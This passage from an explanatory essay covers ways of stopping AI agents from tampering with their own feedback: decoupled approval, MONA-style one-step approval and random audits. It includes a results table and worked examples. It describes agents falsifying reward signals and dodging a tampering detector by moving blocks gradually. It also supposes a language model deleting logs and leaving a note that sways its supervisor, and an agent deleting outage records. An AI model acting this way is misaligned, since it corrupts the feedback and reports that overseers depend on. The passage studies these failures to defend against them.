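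The protection covers only influence that comes through the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can do nothing but answer and that nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring system. If, while researching the question, a forecasting agent persuaded a source to publish a false statement, the agent would still benefit because the scoring system would read that statement.

### Asking about a different action

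Decoupled approval is meant to keep training from reinforcing an agent's tampering with its own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent choose two actions independently, carry out one and ask a supervisor about the other. The agent learns only from the supervisor's approval of the action it asked about.

Suppose an agent can maintain a server, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper with the rating system, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and maintenance gets 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time raises ratings by 5 on average, whichever action it asks about. Maintenance then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favors maintenance.

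Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could falsify it by moving a block. The table gives a range wherever the researchers tried two learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
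| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Feedback stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that some tampering was accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. The supervisor already considers long-term consequences when rating an action, so the agent considers only one step at a time and doesn't look for chances to tamper. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering with one algorithm and cut it by two-thirds with the other.

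The tampering detector had caught every case in tests on a separate agent, but it failed when the researchers used it to penalize tampering. The penalized agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. This assumption fails if an action makes the supervisor think better of that same action. For example, a language model might delete a log and leave a note explaining that deletion is standard practice. A supervisor who later read the note might approve of deleting logs, and training would then reinforce the behavior. A language model can persuade a supervisor this way much more easily than an agent that pushes blocks can, and the study did not test language models.

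The supervisor must also be able to judge actions that the agent never carried out. In the experiment, a program trained on the true rewards did this, but a person would find it harder. *MONA* (2025) keeps the approval and the one-step learning but leaves out the decoupling. An agent trained this way has no reason to write a harmless-looking script today to erase a log tomorrow, unless the supervisor approves of the script. It could still gain by erasing the log in a single step. *MONA* accepts this risk because single-step cheating is easier to deal with.

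### Auditing at random

The rule for unread forecasts also suggests how to use a thorough check that is too expensive to run every time. An operator could pick cases at random after the work is done, investigate them fully, and pay only for those that pass.

In the server example, the operator paid 100 for a month with a clean log, and deleting outages paid better than maintenance. Suppose the operator instead picks one month in 20, checks customers' records to find out whether the server went down, and pays 2,000 if it didn't. The expected reward for a month without outages is still 100. If this check misses 10% of deletions, deleting outages raises the chance of passing from 0.2 to only 0.28. The agent gains 3 from this after the cost of 5, compared with 20 from honest maintenance. The operator doesn't need a penalty, which helps when a reward can't fall below zero.

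Auditing only some of the work saves money with an agent that plans ahead, because the prospect of an audit affects every month's work. It saves much less in training, where an unaudited attempt earns no reward and so teaches the agent nothing about how to behave, which means each useful example still requires its own investigation.

A developer can save more by using the log for most attempts and giving audits extra weight, as with the AI graders. Suppose honest work succeeds 80% of the time under either check, while tampering passes the log check 95% of the time and an audit 28% of the time. If audits count the same as log checks, the developer has to audit more than 22% of attempts for honest work to earn more than tampering. If audits count ten times as much, about 3% is enough, although training becomes noisier because a few results matter so much. Here too, the agent must not be able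 to tell which attempts the developer will audit.

Auditing more often can't make up for audits that miss too many deletions. On a server where honest maintenance succeeds only 30% of the time, the investigator has to detect more than seven in eight deletions to keep tampering from earning more, even if the developer audits every attempt.
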